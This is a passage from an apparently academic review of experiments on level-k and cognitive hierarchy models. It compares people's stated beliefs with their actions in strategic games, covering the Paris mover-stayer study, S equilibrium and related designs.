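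Moderate uncertainty can produce a lot of apparent inconsistency between actions and reported beliefs. Suppose there are two actions, and the belief draws behind the action and the report each fall on the wrong side of the indifference point independently with probability ε. The action and the report agree if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An ε of 8 percent gives a best-response rate of 85 percent, the same as Player 2's in the X games, and an ε of 15 percent gives Nyarko and Schotter's 75 percent.

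In the main experiment, 55 participants faced 24 tasks with four labelled boxes. They won €7 if they chose a different box from a randomly drawn participant in an earlier study, so the best reply was the box they thought that participant was least likely to have chosen. Before each choice they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices. When their reported beliefs implied a single best reply, they chose it 68 percent of the time, a corrected share of 58 percent. The researchers were surprised that more information made no difference overall, and they developed the sampling model afterwards to explain why.

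The model implies that information reduces uncertainty when it agrees with what a person already thought, and can increase it when it doesn't. When the box a participant called least likely was also the least common in the data shown, the fitted best-response rate rose from about 74 percent with no information to 81 percent with full information. When the two boxes differed, it fell from 62 to about 47 percent.

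This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wolff and Folli sort the cases by the reported belief. Someone who has seen all 360 choices and still names the wrong box as least likely may have misreported her belief. If she then acts on the data, she counts as inconsistent, so the same pattern appears without any sampling.

Their next experiment is better evidence. Another 58 participants stated each belief twice, seven seconds apart, and received no new information in between. Over six rounds, 43 of them changed their minds at least twice about which box was least likely. Those whose action matched their first statement were about 20 percentage points less likely to change. Participants read in the question that the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time. This may have encouraged changes, but it wouldn't explain that difference.

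In a final experiment, participants also rated how certain they were. Best-response rates were about 4 percentage points higher when a participant was one standard deviation more certain than usual. This estimate excludes 30 of the 110 participants, under a rule set in advance, because they had chosen the box they rated most likely in at least half the rounds. As predicted, greater uncertainty seems to lower best-response rates, but the effect is small, and most of the inconsistency probably has other causes.

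### Deliberation and attention

Making subjects rank the payoffs and forecast the opponents' choices before acting didn't help much in the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues. On average, these subjects gave 52 percent probability to the opponent's level-1 action. The best reply to that action is the level-2 action, but they chose it only 41 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the level-1 action. (In some of the games the two coincide.)

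Many of these mistakes were expensive. Subjects who failed to best-reply gave up £2 of expected earnings on average, in games where no payoff exceeded £10. Allowing for ordinary risk aversion left the rate at 54 percent. But subjects were less likely to choose the best reply if it risked the lowest payoff in the game. This resembles Player 1's preference in the X games for the action that would probably win something. In both experiments, people seem to have followed simple rules about good and bad outcomes instead of weighing every payoff by its probability.

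Polonio and Coricelli (2019), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games using eye-tracking*, recorded which payoffs people looked at. Their 72 subjects played Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's fourteen games and four coordination games, once each, without feedback. Half the sessions began with all the choices and half with all the belief statements. The researchers grouped subjects by the pattern of their eye movements in each task, then checked what each group had chosen and predicted.

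About a third of the subjects paid considerable attention to the opponent's payoffs both when choosing an action and when stating beliefs. They played the level-2 action and expected the opponent to play the level-1 action, as the model requires. A group of similar size looked mostly at their own payoffs when choosing and almost exclusively at the opponent's when stating beliefs. They played the level-1 action but expected the opponent to play level 1 too. Others compared the two players' payoffs cell by cell, and their choices fitted a preference for high total payoffs and small differences between the players' payoffs.

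Overall, the more subjects looked at the opponent's payoffs while choosing, the more often they best-replied to their stated beliefs. Looking may not cause this consistency, since someone who already intends to predict the opponent will look at those payoffs anyway. Alempaki and colleagues' result suggests that having the information isn't enough to make people best-reply, because their subjects had their own forecasts on the screen as they chose. But the eye movements show that the second group approached the two tasks differently, which Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker could only infer from the answers.

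### What noise can and cannot explain

Noise makes single belief statements less useful for testing level-k. In a game with two actions, a level-1 player whose statements spread over 23 points around 50 percent is still easy to distinguish from someone who is certain. But a single statement can't show that her belief is exactly uniform, and it can't reliably distinguish a level-2 player who is certain from a cognitive hierarchy player who gives the favoured action 80 percent when the average level is 1.5.

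Noise also biases reports of extreme beliefs towards the middle. A level-2 player is certain of the opponent's action, and a report of certainty can err in only one direction, whereas a report of a level-1 belief can err in either. On average, noise therefore makes level-2 beliefs look more like level-1 beliefs. In the fourteen games, stated beliefs looked deeper than actions, so noisy reporting would have hidden part of that gap rather than created it.

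If the action and the report are draws from the same distribution, as the sampling model assumes, the share of people who choose an action must equal the share of reports to which it is a best reply, apart from sampling error. Individuals may be inconsistent, but the group as a whole can't appear more strategic in one task than in the other. Polonio and Coricelli's second group violates this, because its members play level 1 although level 2 is the best reply to their reported beliefs. A wider distribution would produce more mismatches, but as many people would play level 2 while reporting beliefs to which level 1 is the best reply as would do the reverse.

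The X games show a different violation of best response. At X = 5, U is the best reply only if Player 1 gives L a probability above 80 percent. His median forecast was 70 percent, and U was the best reply to fewer than half of his stated beliefs, yet he chose it 61 percent of the time in the second stage. Payoff-sensitive errors would not explain this, since U earns at most 5 points more than D when it is the better choice and can earn up to 20 fewer when it is not. Here the actions look at least as deep as the beliefs, as if Player 1 concluded that his opponent would play L and then ignored his own doubts. This differs from the pattern in the fourteen games and suggests that how people turn a forecast into a choice depends on the payoffs as well as on their level.

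## The same games answered four times over two days (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann)

Friedman and Ward asked the same question five times and found that people's answers varied a good deal. But their six main games differed in only one payoff, so they could say little about whether someone who reasons at level 2 in one game also does so in a very different game. Hyndman and colleagues repeated twelve different three-by-three games, so they could compare how much a person's beliefs varied within the same game and across different games.

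### The design

Repeated deletion of dominated actions solves four of the games. Another four, including G1, have one equilibrium that deleting single actions does not reach, and the last four have two equilibria. Each game also had a disguised version with the same best replies. Its rows and columns were reordered and, in all but one game, every payoff was raised or lowered by up to three points. In the disguised G1, for example, the cell that originally paid 75 and 90 is in the opposite corner and pays 72 and 87.

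On the first day, 90 students in Paris played 24 rounds. Of these, 72 returned either the next day or a week later for 24 more, and by the end they had played each game four times, in one version or the other. The 18 who dropped out had behaved much like the rest on the first day. Subjects kept the role of Row or Column throughout and played with a randomly drawn partner each round. They stated a belief, then chose an action, and saw no results until the end of the second day. Hyndman and colleagues checked for learning and found none.

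A forecast earned 10 points minus 5 times the sum of squared errors. A perfect forecast earned 10 points, one that put all its probability on the wrong action earned nothing, and a uniform one earned 6.67 whatever happened. A point was worth about three quarters of a euro cent. Since payoffs in the original games ran from 10 to 94 points, subjects had much more at stake in their actions than in their forecasts.

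### One triangle for all the games

Beliefs about different games concern different actions, so an experimenter can't compare them directly. Hyndman and colleagues relabelled the opponent's three actions as L1 (the action a level-1 opponent would choose), L2 (the action a level-2 opponent would choose) and the remaining action. Every belief is then a point in the same triangle. The centre is the level-1 belief, the L1 corner is the level-2 belief, and the L2 corner is the level-3 belief.

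Suppose a Row player reports 60 percent on l, 25 on m and 15 on r in both G1 and G3. In G1, Column's L1 action is l and his L2 action is m, so her report is closer to the level-2 belief. In G3 the two actions are reversed, so the same report is closer to the level-3 belief. The method works only when the L1 and L2 actions differ, which rules out one game for each role and leaves 3,512 belief statements.

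*Identification and testing of modes in beliefs* (Haruvy, 2002) had already described a way to find peaks in such triangles by estimating where stated beliefs are densest, and Hyndman and colleagues used its smoothing method. Smoothing spreads each stated belief over the area around it, so near an edge some of the weight would fall outside the triangle. The method reflects this weight back inside, because corner beliefs would otherwise look rarer than they are.

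Two undated University of Texas web pages, *The Experiments* and *The Data*, describe what appear to be the data behind this earlier work. In a 1997 session, 22 students played 24 symmetric games in which the level-1, level-2 and equilibrium actions were all different. For each game they had to enter a belief about the other participants' choices, and the computer picked the best reply to it. An action therefore could not contradict the stated belief. But payment depended only on the action, so a player had no reason to prefer one belief to another with the same best reply.

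### Where the beliefs fell

On average, the Paris subjects put 44 percent on the opponent's L1 action, 32 percent on the L2 action and 23 percent on the other action. When Hyndman and colleagues averaged the same reports by position on the screen, each position received almost exactly a third. The extra weight on the L1 action must therefore come from the payoffs.

The reported beliefs cluster in ways that can't be seen in the averages. By far the highest peak in the triangle is at 33, 35 and 32 percent, almost exactly the uniform belief. The next highest is at the level-2 belief, and there are lower peaks at the other two corners and at an even split between the L1 and L2 actions. Most of the remaining reports lie around the line from the centre to the L1 corner. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model would report a belief on that line, because her belief is a mixture of uniform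 play and the L1 action. A level-2 player who is certain of the L1 action but reports her belief carelessly might also report a point there, so the two can't be distinguished from their positions in the triangle.

Subjects showed little sign of expecting equilibrium play. In the games with one equilibrium, the opponent's equilibrium action is always his L1 or L2 action. Someone who expected equilibrium would assign more probability to the L1 action when it was also the equilibrium action, but subjects assigned it only 0.07 percentage points more. The difference for the L2 action was about 2 points, which could be chance.

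The best-response rate was 62.6 percent, or 44 percent after the rough correction used for the other studies. It was 70 to 85 percent for beliefs in the corners and also relatively high near the centre. It was lower for beliefs in between, and lowest for reports of about 60 percent on the L1 action, 5 percent on the L2 action and 35 percent on the other. When subjects' own L1 and L2 actions differed, they chose the L1 action 52 percent of the time and the L2 action 36 percent.

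### The same game and a different game

Hyndman and colleagues measured how far a belief moved between two reports on a scale where 1 is the furthest it could have moved. Successive reports about the same game were 0.28 apart on average, and reports about different games were 0.37 apart. Random reports would be 0.46 apart. The average for different games was therefore about halfway between the same-game average, which reflects ordinary noise from repetition, and the distance expected from random reports.

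Actions show a similar pattern. When subjects played a game again, they repeated their previous action 66 percent of the time. From one game to the next, they chose an action at the same level only about 50 percent of the time. If choices were drawn independently from the overall frequencies of the three kinds of action, successive choices would match about 42 percent of the time, so a person's level in one game only weakly predicts her level in the next.

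Disguising a game or waiting until another day mattered less, each increasing the average distance between reports about the same game by roughly a tenth. Subjects were more likely to change their action when their new belief implied a different best reply, which supports Friedman and Ward's conclusion that the beliefs themselves vary, not just the reports.

The researchers were surprised to find that, compared with what random reports would produce, beliefs were least stable in the games that deletion solves and most stable in those with two equilibria. Anyone who carried out the deletion would reach the same answer every time, so few subjects can have done it reliably.

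### The mover-stayer model

These patterns could arise if everyone changes level now and then, or if some people never do and others do constantly. Hyndman and colleagues estimated a model that allows for both. It assumes that subjects produced their reports as follows:

1. Each person is either a "stayer" or a "mover".
2. A stayer draws one underlying belief and holds it in all the games. A mover draws a new one for each game but keeps it for all four meetings with that game.
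3. There are four possible underlying beliefs. Three are the corners of the triangle. The fourth lies somewhere inside, and the data determine where.
4. Each report is a noisy version of the underlying belief. A report's probability density is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected forecast payment, as in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's model. Stayers have one value of λ and movers another.

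To see how the model tells the groups apart, write d(r, q) for the density of report r when the underlying belief is q. The likelihood of one person's reports is then

- for a stayer: Σ s(q) × Π d(r, q), with the product taken over all her reports
- for a mover: the product, over games, of Σ m(q) × Π d(r, q), with the inner product taken over her reports about that game

where s(q) and m(q) are the probabilities that a stayer and a mover draw belief q, and each sum runs over the four beliefs. A stayer needs one belief that fits everything she reported. A mover can use a different belief for each game, but every new draw multiplies in another probability below 1. The model therefore favours the stayer account when a single belief fits nearly as well as twelve separate ones.

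The 2013 paper gives these estimates:

| | Stayers | Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects | 28.5% | 71.5% |
| Belief inside the triangle | 99% | 20% |
| Certain of the L1 action (level-2 belief) | 0% | 49% |
| Certain of the L2 action (level-3 belief) | 0% | 22% |
| Certain of the other action | 0% | 10% |
| Precision λ | 2.24 | 0.26 |

The version published in 2022 reports a lower share of stayers, about 23 percent, with movers making up the other 77 percent. In both versions, the stayers expect little sophistication from their opponents. Using the 2013 estimates, the model assigns nearly every subject to one of the two groups with a probability close to 1.

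The belief inside the triangle is 0.43 on the L1 action, 0.32 on the L2 action and 0.25 on the other. This is close to uniform, but the standard errors are about 0.004, so the difference from uniform is clearly not chance. On average, stayers think the opponent is a little more likely to choose the L1 action, so they are not quite the level-1 players of the theory.

This small lean away from uniform can change a player's best reply. In G1, a Row player with this belief still does best with B, her level-1 action. A Column player who gives B, M and T these three probabilities expects 55.7 from m and 53.5 from l, so his best reply is m, the level-2 action. An analyst who treated his belief as uniform would predict l and count his choice of m as a mistake.

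### Two estimates of how many people are at each level

The formula derived earlier for a mixed population gives the shares of levels 1, 2 and 3 from average beliefs alone. The level-1 share is three times the average on the other action, 3 × 0.234, or about 70 percent. Subtracting 0.234 from the averages on the L1 and L2 actions leaves 21 percent for level 2 and 9 percent for level 3. The mover-stayer model gives a very different answer for the same reports:

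| | Near-uniform | Level 2 | Level 3 | Certain of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, from actual averages | 70% | 21% | 9% | – |
| Formula, from the model's underlying beliefs | 53% | 35% | 11% | – |
| Mover-stayer model | 42% | 35% | 16% | 7% |

The middle row helps explain the gap. It applies the formula to the averages subjects would have reported if they had stated the model's underlying beliefs without noise. The formula assumes that only level-1 players give the other action any weight. In the model, people who are certain of that action contribute 7 points to its average and the near-uniform group contributes 11. The formula attributes all 18 points to level-1 players and multiplies them by three.

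The rest of the gap reflects noise, which pulls reports of certainty towards the middle and so moves some weight from the L1 action to the other action. Movers hold nearly all the corner beliefs in the model, and they report much less precisely than stayers. In the actual reports, the average weight on the other action was 23 percent instead of 18, and the formula again triples the extra five points. The average weight on the L1 action was 44 percent instead of 53, so the estimate for level 2 falls from 35 to 21 percent.

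The model is probably more accurate about the near-uniform group, because it uses individual reports and allows for noise. Its estimates of the other groups' shares depend heavily on the four beliefs it permits. These don't include the belief of a mover who expects the L1 action with a probability of 0.7, so the model must treat her as either certain and noisy or near-uniform and noisy. Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson (2001), in *Modeling And Testing For Heterogeneity In Observed Strategic Behavior*, compared two ways of modelling the differences among people of the same type. One attributes these differences to errors in calculation, while the other lets people's beliefs vary around a common peak. The mover-stayer model allows only noise around its four beliefs, so it can't distinguish movers who are certain but report their beliefs with error from movers who accurately report moderate beliefs.

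The noise assumption also affects the finding that nobody stays at level 2, because some consistent level-2 players might be classified as movers. All stayers share one precision, and the near-uniform group makes it high. Suppose a player expects the L1 action in every game but reports this sloppily. A mover would draw the level-2 belief in all eleven usable games only about once in 2,700 times, which is evidence that she is a stayer. But she makes 44 reports about those games. If the stayers' high precision makes each report, on average, more than about 16 percent less likely than the movers' precision does, the reports outweigh that evidence and she is classified as a mover.

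### Whether risk aversion explains the uniform reports

Extremely risk-averse people would report the uniform belief in every game to secure the 6.67 points, and the model would classify them as stayers. Hyndman and colleagues argue that this did not happen. They reason that risk aversion would distort reports but not actions, so people should best-respond to their reported beliefs less often as those reports approach the uniform belief.

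They found no clear fall in how often subjects best-replied to their stated beliefs. Stayers did so 2.7 percentage points less often than movers, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.39). When they split subjects into two to ten groups by average distance from the centre, best-response rates did not differ significantly in any split.

This is decent evidence that people don't hide strong beliefs, but much weaker evidence that they don't hide mild ones, because a mild belief often has the same best reply as the uniform belief. In G1, Row's best reply remains B until she puts about 61 percent on l, if she splits the rest evenly. A cautious Row player who believes l has a 50 percent chance could report one third for each action and play B, and she would still count as consistent.

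The test also lacks power. Across subjects, the best-response rate rose with distance from the centre, as risk aversion predicts. The slope was 0.17, with a p-value of 0.11. At that slope, someone whose reports were on average 0.3 further from the centre would best-respond about 5 percentage points more often. With 90 subjects, an effect of this size is hard to distinguish from zero.

The size of the payments is a better reason to doubt that risk aversion explains the reports. A whole forecast was worth at most about 7.5 cents, and few people are noticeably cautious about such a sum unless the possibility of scoring zero itself bothers them. Hyndman and colleagues also cite Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), who found very little difference between reports under the quadratic rule and under rules that risk aversion does not affect.

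The same small payments make laziness a more plausible worry. A subject whose belief is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 loses less than a quarter of a point, or about 0.2 cents, by typing one third for each action, and she avoids having to put numbers on a vague opinion. The consistency test would usually miss this for the same reason that it misses mild risk aversion.

Near-uniform reports were also a reasonable strategy. Where the two actions differed, subjects chose the L1 action 52 percent of the time, so a forecaster who was always certain of it could expect only about 5.2 points a round, against 6.67 for a uniform report. By reporting near-uniform beliefs, stayers earned about half a point more per forecast than movers. But movers' beliefs were a better guide to action, because the best reply to them was the best reply to the opponent's actual choice more often, by 8.5 percentage points.

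### Level as a personal trait

A level-k player's level is a belief about the opponent, and the theory doesn't require her to hold the same belief in every game. She might reasonably expect people to think harder in some games than in others. But experimenters often treat level as a characteristic of the person, measuring it in one set of games and using it to predict choices in another. If most people are movers, those predictions will often fail. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that level-k describes behaviour well in any given game but is less reliable as a single account of what people expect across different games.

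The stayers give little support to the idea of a trait. A uniform belief is the same in every game and requires no calculation, so someone who always answers 33, 33 and 34 is stable whether or not she has a stable way of reasoning. Staying at level 2 requires working out the opponent's L1 action in each game. The students in *The Data* give the idea more support. Excluding three whose beliefs mostly followed the largest payoff in the table, ten of the other 19 entered the same type of belief in more than half of the 24 games, and at least seven of those ten favoured something other than the uniform belief. However, the students could revise earlier answers, which was meant to encourage each of them to apply one model of the others throughout.

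Being a stayer seems to be related to gender. Two thirds of the stayers were women, while 70 percent of the movers were men. Neither the subject's role nor year of study made a detectable difference. The experiment doesn't show why men and women differed, but risk attitudes, effort and confidence could all contribute.

Other evidence on whether levels persist is mixed. Hyndman and colleagues report that Georganas, Healy and Weber found levels inferred from actions to be moderately stable at best. This stability depended on the class of games, and quizzes designed to measure strategic reasoning and general intelligence did not predict it well. Camerer and colleagues' evidence for stability concerns the distribution of levels in a population, which could stay the same even if individuals' levels change. A later section discusses persistence using levels inferred from team messages.

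One response is to build the changes into the model. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, allows the same person to use more than one mode of strategic reasoning, instead of assigning each person a single level, and gives conditions under which data on actions can identify the model. The model doesn't explain why someone switches.

The 2022 version of the Paris study suggests a reason: subjects may be attracted to the action with the highest possible payoff. A person who follows this rule all the time can look as if she keeps changing level. Suppose Row always expects Column to go for Column's own largest payoff:

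| Game | Column's L1 action | Column's L2 action | Column's largest payoff | Row's belief looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | l | m | 90, from l | Level 2 |
| G7 | l | m | 87, from m | Level 3 |
| G3 | m | l | 73, from r | Neither |

Over the twelve games, her belief would look like level 2 in three, level 3 in five and neither in two. The other two games are G2, where the L1 and L2 actions coincide, and G9, where two actions tie for the largest payoff. A Column player who followed the same rule would look like level 2 in four games, level 3 in four and neither in one. The model would classify both players as movers, although neither changes how she thinks. The rule can't explain all the movers' beliefs, because it produces at least as many level-3 beliefs as level-2 beliefs, while the movers' beliefs fitted level 2 more than twice as often as level 3.

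## Games with identical level-k predictions but different play (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023)

If people change level from game to game, as most of the Paris subjects seemed to, an analyst can explain almost any change in play as a change in levels. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola looked for games where this explanation is harder to use. They compare pairs of games with the same level-k hierarchy, meaning that each level above 0 chooses the same action in both. The model predicts the same play in both games unless the mix of levels differs between them.

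### Two games with one hierarchy

The first pair are symmetric games for three players, who each choose R, B or Y. In both games, Y is the best reply to uniform play, so level 1 plays Y. B is the best reply when the others play Y and also when they play B, so level 2 and every higher level play B. The games differ in how many beliefs make Y the best reply. Call them Wide, where Y is the best reply to a large part of the belief simplex, and Narrow, where that part is much smaller. (The paper labels them G2 and G3, but they are unrelated to the Paris games with similar names.)

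| Percent | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, average stated belief | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Wide, choices | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Narrow, average stated belief | 22 | 46 | 32 |
| Narrow, choices | 7 | 66 | 27 |

Stated beliefs did not differ significantly between the two games (p > 0.6), but choices did (p < 0.001). Goeree and García-Pola attribute the difference in choices to the regions of beliefs that support each action. The region that supports Y is larger in Wide and contains more of the beliefs that subjects stated.

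The table gives a player's own payoffs in a simpler pair of two-player games, invented here for illustration. The games differ only in X, which is 100 in one and 35 in the other.

| Own action | Against R | Against B | Against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| **Y** | X | 40 | 40 |

B averages 36.7 against uniform play, while Y averages 60 if X is 100 and 38.3 if X is 35, so level 1 plays Y in both games. B is the best reply to Y and to itself (50 compared with 40), so all higher levels play B in both.

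A player who gives R probability r expects 50 − 40r from B and 40 + (X − 40)r from Y. When X is 100, Y is better if r is above 10 percent, which covers 81 percent of the area of the simplex. When X is 35, r has to be above 29 percent, which covers 51 percent. A player with the average belief from Wide, which puts 25 percent on R, should therefore play Y in the first game and B in the second. Level-k predicts the same play in both games because it uses only the beliefs at the exact centre of the simplex and two of its corners, and the best response to each of these is the same in both games.

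This explanation doesn't fit the data very well. If Y's region drove choices, the two games should differ mainly in how often people chose Y, but that share differed by only three percentage points. Most of the difference was in how often they chose R and B. The region of beliefs supporting an action also can't explain much about people who choose against their beliefs, and many did. In Wide, only 37 percent of choices were best replies to the subject's own stated belief, hardly more than chance, and 43 percent were the worst of the three replies. In Narrow, 57 percent were best replies.

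The small p-value for choices also calls for some caution, because a test that counts all 540 choices as independent would overstate the evidence. The 270 choices in each game came from only 18 people playing 15 rounds, who saw their opponents' choices after every round. The average beliefs were not significantly different, but they moved in the same direction as the choices, with B up and both other actions down.

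### Why free level shares can fit any choices

Even a real difference in choices does not refute level-k if the analyst can choose new level shares for each game. *S Equilibrium* shows this with a symmetric two-by-two game, where the payoffs are again the player's own.

| Own action | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 |

Against uniform play, A has an average payoff of 1 and B has an average payoff of 0.5, so level-1 players choose A. Level-2 players expect A and choose B, level-3 players expect B and choose A, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. If 37 percent of people choose A, a population with 37 percent at level 1 and 63 percent at level 2 fits perfectly. Some mix of these two levels fits any other percentage too, so no choice data from this game could contradict the model.

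One remedy is to restrict the shares. Suppose levels follow a Poisson distribution with average τ. Level-0 players make up e^(−τ) of the population and choose A half the time, and the odd levels make up (1 − e^(−2τ))/2. The share choosing A is then

1/2 + (e^(−τ) − e^(−2τ))/2.

This is never below 1/2, and it peaks at 5/8 when τ is about 0.69. An observed share of 37 percent would now contradict the model, given enough data. But the prediction depends on the assumption that levels follow a Poisson distribution.

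Level-k can also reproduce the choices in Wide and Narrow exactly if the shares of players at each level can differ between the games. Only level-0 players choose R, and they do so a third of the time, so their share is three times the frequency of R. This gives 60 percent level 0, 10 percent level 1 and 30 percent at higher levels in Wide, and 21, 20 and 59 percent in Narrow. The data reject a single set of shares for both games. Different people played the two games, so the analyst would have to say that the Wide group happened to contain far more random players, or that something about Wide made people choose at random.

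Goeree and García-Pola therefore penalize a theory for flexibility. They use a measure from Selten (1991), the rate at which a theory's predictions come true minus the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything scores zero. When the shares of the levels are left free, level-k allows a third of all possible choice frequencies in both Wide and Narrow, and it scores 0.44 and 0.61. Their own alternative, S equilibrium, scores 0.33 and 0.52. Level-k thus does better on this measure in the two games that illustrate its failure, but S equilibrium scores higher in ten of the experiment's thirteen games and has the higher overall score, 0.52 against 0.30.

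Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) take a related approach in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* They generate random hypothetical data sets that meet some basic requirements, and call a model unrestrictive if it fits nearly all of them well. The models they test include the Poisson cognitive hierarchy.

### What stated beliefs add

Suppose nobody is at level 0. In the two-by-two game, anyone who chooses B must then be at an even level, and so certain that the opponent will choose A. Anyone who chooses A is either at level 1 and thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose A or B, or at a higher odd level and certain that the opponent will choose B. If a share a of the population chooses A, the average probability that people assign to the opponent choosing A must therefore lie between 1 − a and 1 − a/2. If 60 percent choose A, that average must be between 40 and 70 percent, however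 the population is divided among the levels.

Individual answers provide an even stricter test of the model. A person who chooses B and says that A and B are equally likely contradicts the model, whatever the shares of the levels. Choices alone would not have revealed a problem, since each choice is consistent with some level.

The average beliefs in Wide and Narrow allow a similar check. The possible level-k beliefs are the centre (level 1), certainty of Y (level 2) and certainty of B (level 3 and above). Applying the formula for mixed populations to the average belief in Wide gives 75 percent at level 1, 10 percent at level 2 and 15 percent at level 3 and above. Level 1 players choose Y, so 75 percent of choices should have been Y, but only 30 percent were. In Narrow, the average belief implies 66 percent at level 1, but only 27 percent of choices were Y.

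Noise in the reports could explain part of this gap, since it also inflated the formula's level-1 estimate in the Paris data. Real level-0 players who report uniform beliefs could explain part of it too. In Wide, the choices imply that 70 percent of people are at level 0 or 1, close to the 75 percent implied by beliefs. But in Narrow, choices imply 41 percent and beliefs 66 percent, and most estimates from other experiments include few or no real level-0 players. The mismatch is also in the opposite direction from the one in the fourteen-game study, where beliefs looked more strategic than actions.

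### Thirteen games with feedback

The full experiment had 141 subjects and thirteen symmetric games with three actions each, ten for two players and three for three players. Subjects played most of the games for 15 rounds and three games for 7, with new random partners each round. In every round they chose an action and set three sliders to show how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was.

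Goeree and García-Pola rewarded beliefs through a lottery with a prize of 60 tokens. In each round, they paid subjects for either the belief or the action, picked at random. These are the usual safeguards against risk aversion and hedging, respectively.

Goeree and García-Pola derived level-k's predicted beliefs by starting with a uniform belief for level 1 and repeatedly applying the best reply to get the beliefs of higher levels. Few elicited beliefs matched these predictions in any game. The highest share of matches was 22 percent, in a game where 90 percent of choices were the same action, and four games had no matches. They conclude that beliefs differ from level-k beliefs in all thirteen games. QRE did no better, because average beliefs differed significantly from average choices in every game.

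Counting matches is a very strict test. It rejects the hypothesis that people hold exact level-k beliefs and report them without error, which hardly anyone would defend given how much people's answers vary when they face the same question twice. Someone who is certain of Y but enters 95 percent fails the test, just like someone who expects R. The count therefore can't distinguish level-k beliefs reported with noise from beliefs formed in a completely different way.

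Two of the two-player games, g9 and g10, provide a better test. In both, R is the best reply to uniform play and to itself, so every level from 1 up plays R. Subjects chose R 58 percent of the time in g9 but only 8 percent in g10, where 89 percent of choices were B. No mix of levels can explain the g10 choices, because random level-0 players and higher-level players who choose R would together choose R at least a third of the time, and B and Y equally often.

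The beliefs reported in g10 also do not fit the level-k model. Level 1 assigns each action a probability of one third, and every higher level is certain of R, so no mixture of levels can put more average probability on B than on R. Subjects on average put 70 percent on B and 15 percent on R. Ordinary noise pulls reports towards the centre, so it would not produce a strong lean towards an action that no level favours.

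### How much of level-k survives

An obvious reply is that these subjects were no longer playing for the first time. Crawford's *Strategic Thinking* (2024) presents level-k as a model of initial responses in settings that don't allow learning. In a 15-round game, 14 rounds come after feedback. In g10, 16 people made 240 choices, of which about 19 were R. All 16 could have played R in the first round, as level-k predicts, and the overall figures would look much the same.

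But if everyone began with R, it's hard to see why they would have left it. They would have seen others playing R, and R is the best reply to R. Adding some uniformly random players doesn't change this on average, because R is also the best reply to uniform play and therefore to any mixture of the two. A few unlucky draws might have started a move towards B, particularly since R is the best reply to only a small region of beliefs in g10. I think it's more likely that many people were not playing R to begin with, though only the first-round choices could confirm this.

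A more promising defence of level-k is that people's errors depend on payoffs. The prediction of identical play assumes that people at level 1 and above always choose their best reply. In the invented example, a level-1 player who chooses B instead of Y loses 23.3 points on average when X is 100, but only 1.7 when X is 35. If she makes a mistake more often when it loses her fewer points, as in Stahl and Wilson's original model, she will choose B more often when X is 35. Such a model predicts different play in games with the same hierarchy, and the comparison of Wide and Narrow doesn't rule it out.

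A slightly uneven level-0 could have a similar effect. In the invented example, if level-0 chooses R 25 percent of the time instead of 33, level 1 plays Y when X is 100 and B when X is 35, so the hierarchies are no longer the same. This much unevenness is realistic, since the stayers in the Paris experiment put almost exactly this much weight on the action that neither level 1 nor level 2 would choose. The tests can't rule out an uneven level-0, though the analyst would have to commit to it beforehand.

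With three players, there is also more than one uniform level-0. The two opponents might randomise independently, or a player might imagine them as copies of one random person. An action that pays 30 if the opponents match and nothing otherwise is worth 10 on average against independent opponents and 30 against copies. Crawford reports that the limited evidence favours beliefs closer to copies, so actual level-1 players may not start the hierarchies predicted for Wide and Narrow. This objection does not apply to g9 and g10, which have only two players.

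Ties create a smaller problem in other games. In g3, all three actions earn the same against uniform play. If level-1 players break the tie evenly, players at every level hold uniform beliefs and choose at random. That prediction is wrong, because subjects chose Y 48 percent of the time and R 14 percent. If the model instead allows any choice among tied actions, it predicts nothing in g3, so the data can't disprove it.

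S equilibrium itself requires much less of beliefs. The same action only has to be best under both a player's belief and the opponents' actual choices, and people have to choose that action most often. A parameter limits how common the other actions can be. Overall, 78 percent of stated beliefs met the condition on beliefs. The share was 66 percent in Wide and 95 percent in g10.

That usefully describes how beliefs can be inaccurate without leading people to the wrong action, but the 78 percent is hard to judge by itself. If one action is the best response to most possible beliefs, most beliefs pass however people form them, and if an action is dominant, all of them do. Selten's measure penalises a theory for the size of its set of choices, but Goeree and García-Pola don't apply a similar penalty to the set of beliefs. Their subjects had also seen what others chose, which should help anyone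 identify the best action. In August 2025, the EconPapers index still listed *S Equilibrium* only as a July 2023 working paper.

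## Whether people expect others to reason exactly one step less

In the level-k model, a level-3 player is certain that everyone else is at level 2, even though she also had to work out what a level-1 player would do. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. In games with three actions, such as those in the Paris experiment, a careless report of certainty can look the same as an accurate report of a mixture. With many actions, they look different because careless reports scatter, while a mixture concentrates probability on particular actions, with little in between.

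### Forecasting twenty players at once

Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) designed a game with this property in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*. (Their 2019 paper, probably a later version, reports the same two main findings.) In the smallest version of the game, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 14 and earn that many points. A player earns an extra 100 points for choosing exactly 3 less than the opponent, or an extra 35 for choosing the same number.

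Someone who ignores the opponent picks 14. The best reply to 14 is 11, the best reply to 11 is 8, and the next two best replies are 5 and 2. Fragiadakis and colleagues therefore treat 14 as the level-0 choice. A uniform level-0 gives the same choices from level 1 up, since choosing 11 earns an average of 11 + 135/14 = 20.6 points against random numbers, while choosing 14 earns 16.5. With a uniform level-0, a level-1 player believes that all the numbers are equally likely, rather than that everyone picks 14.

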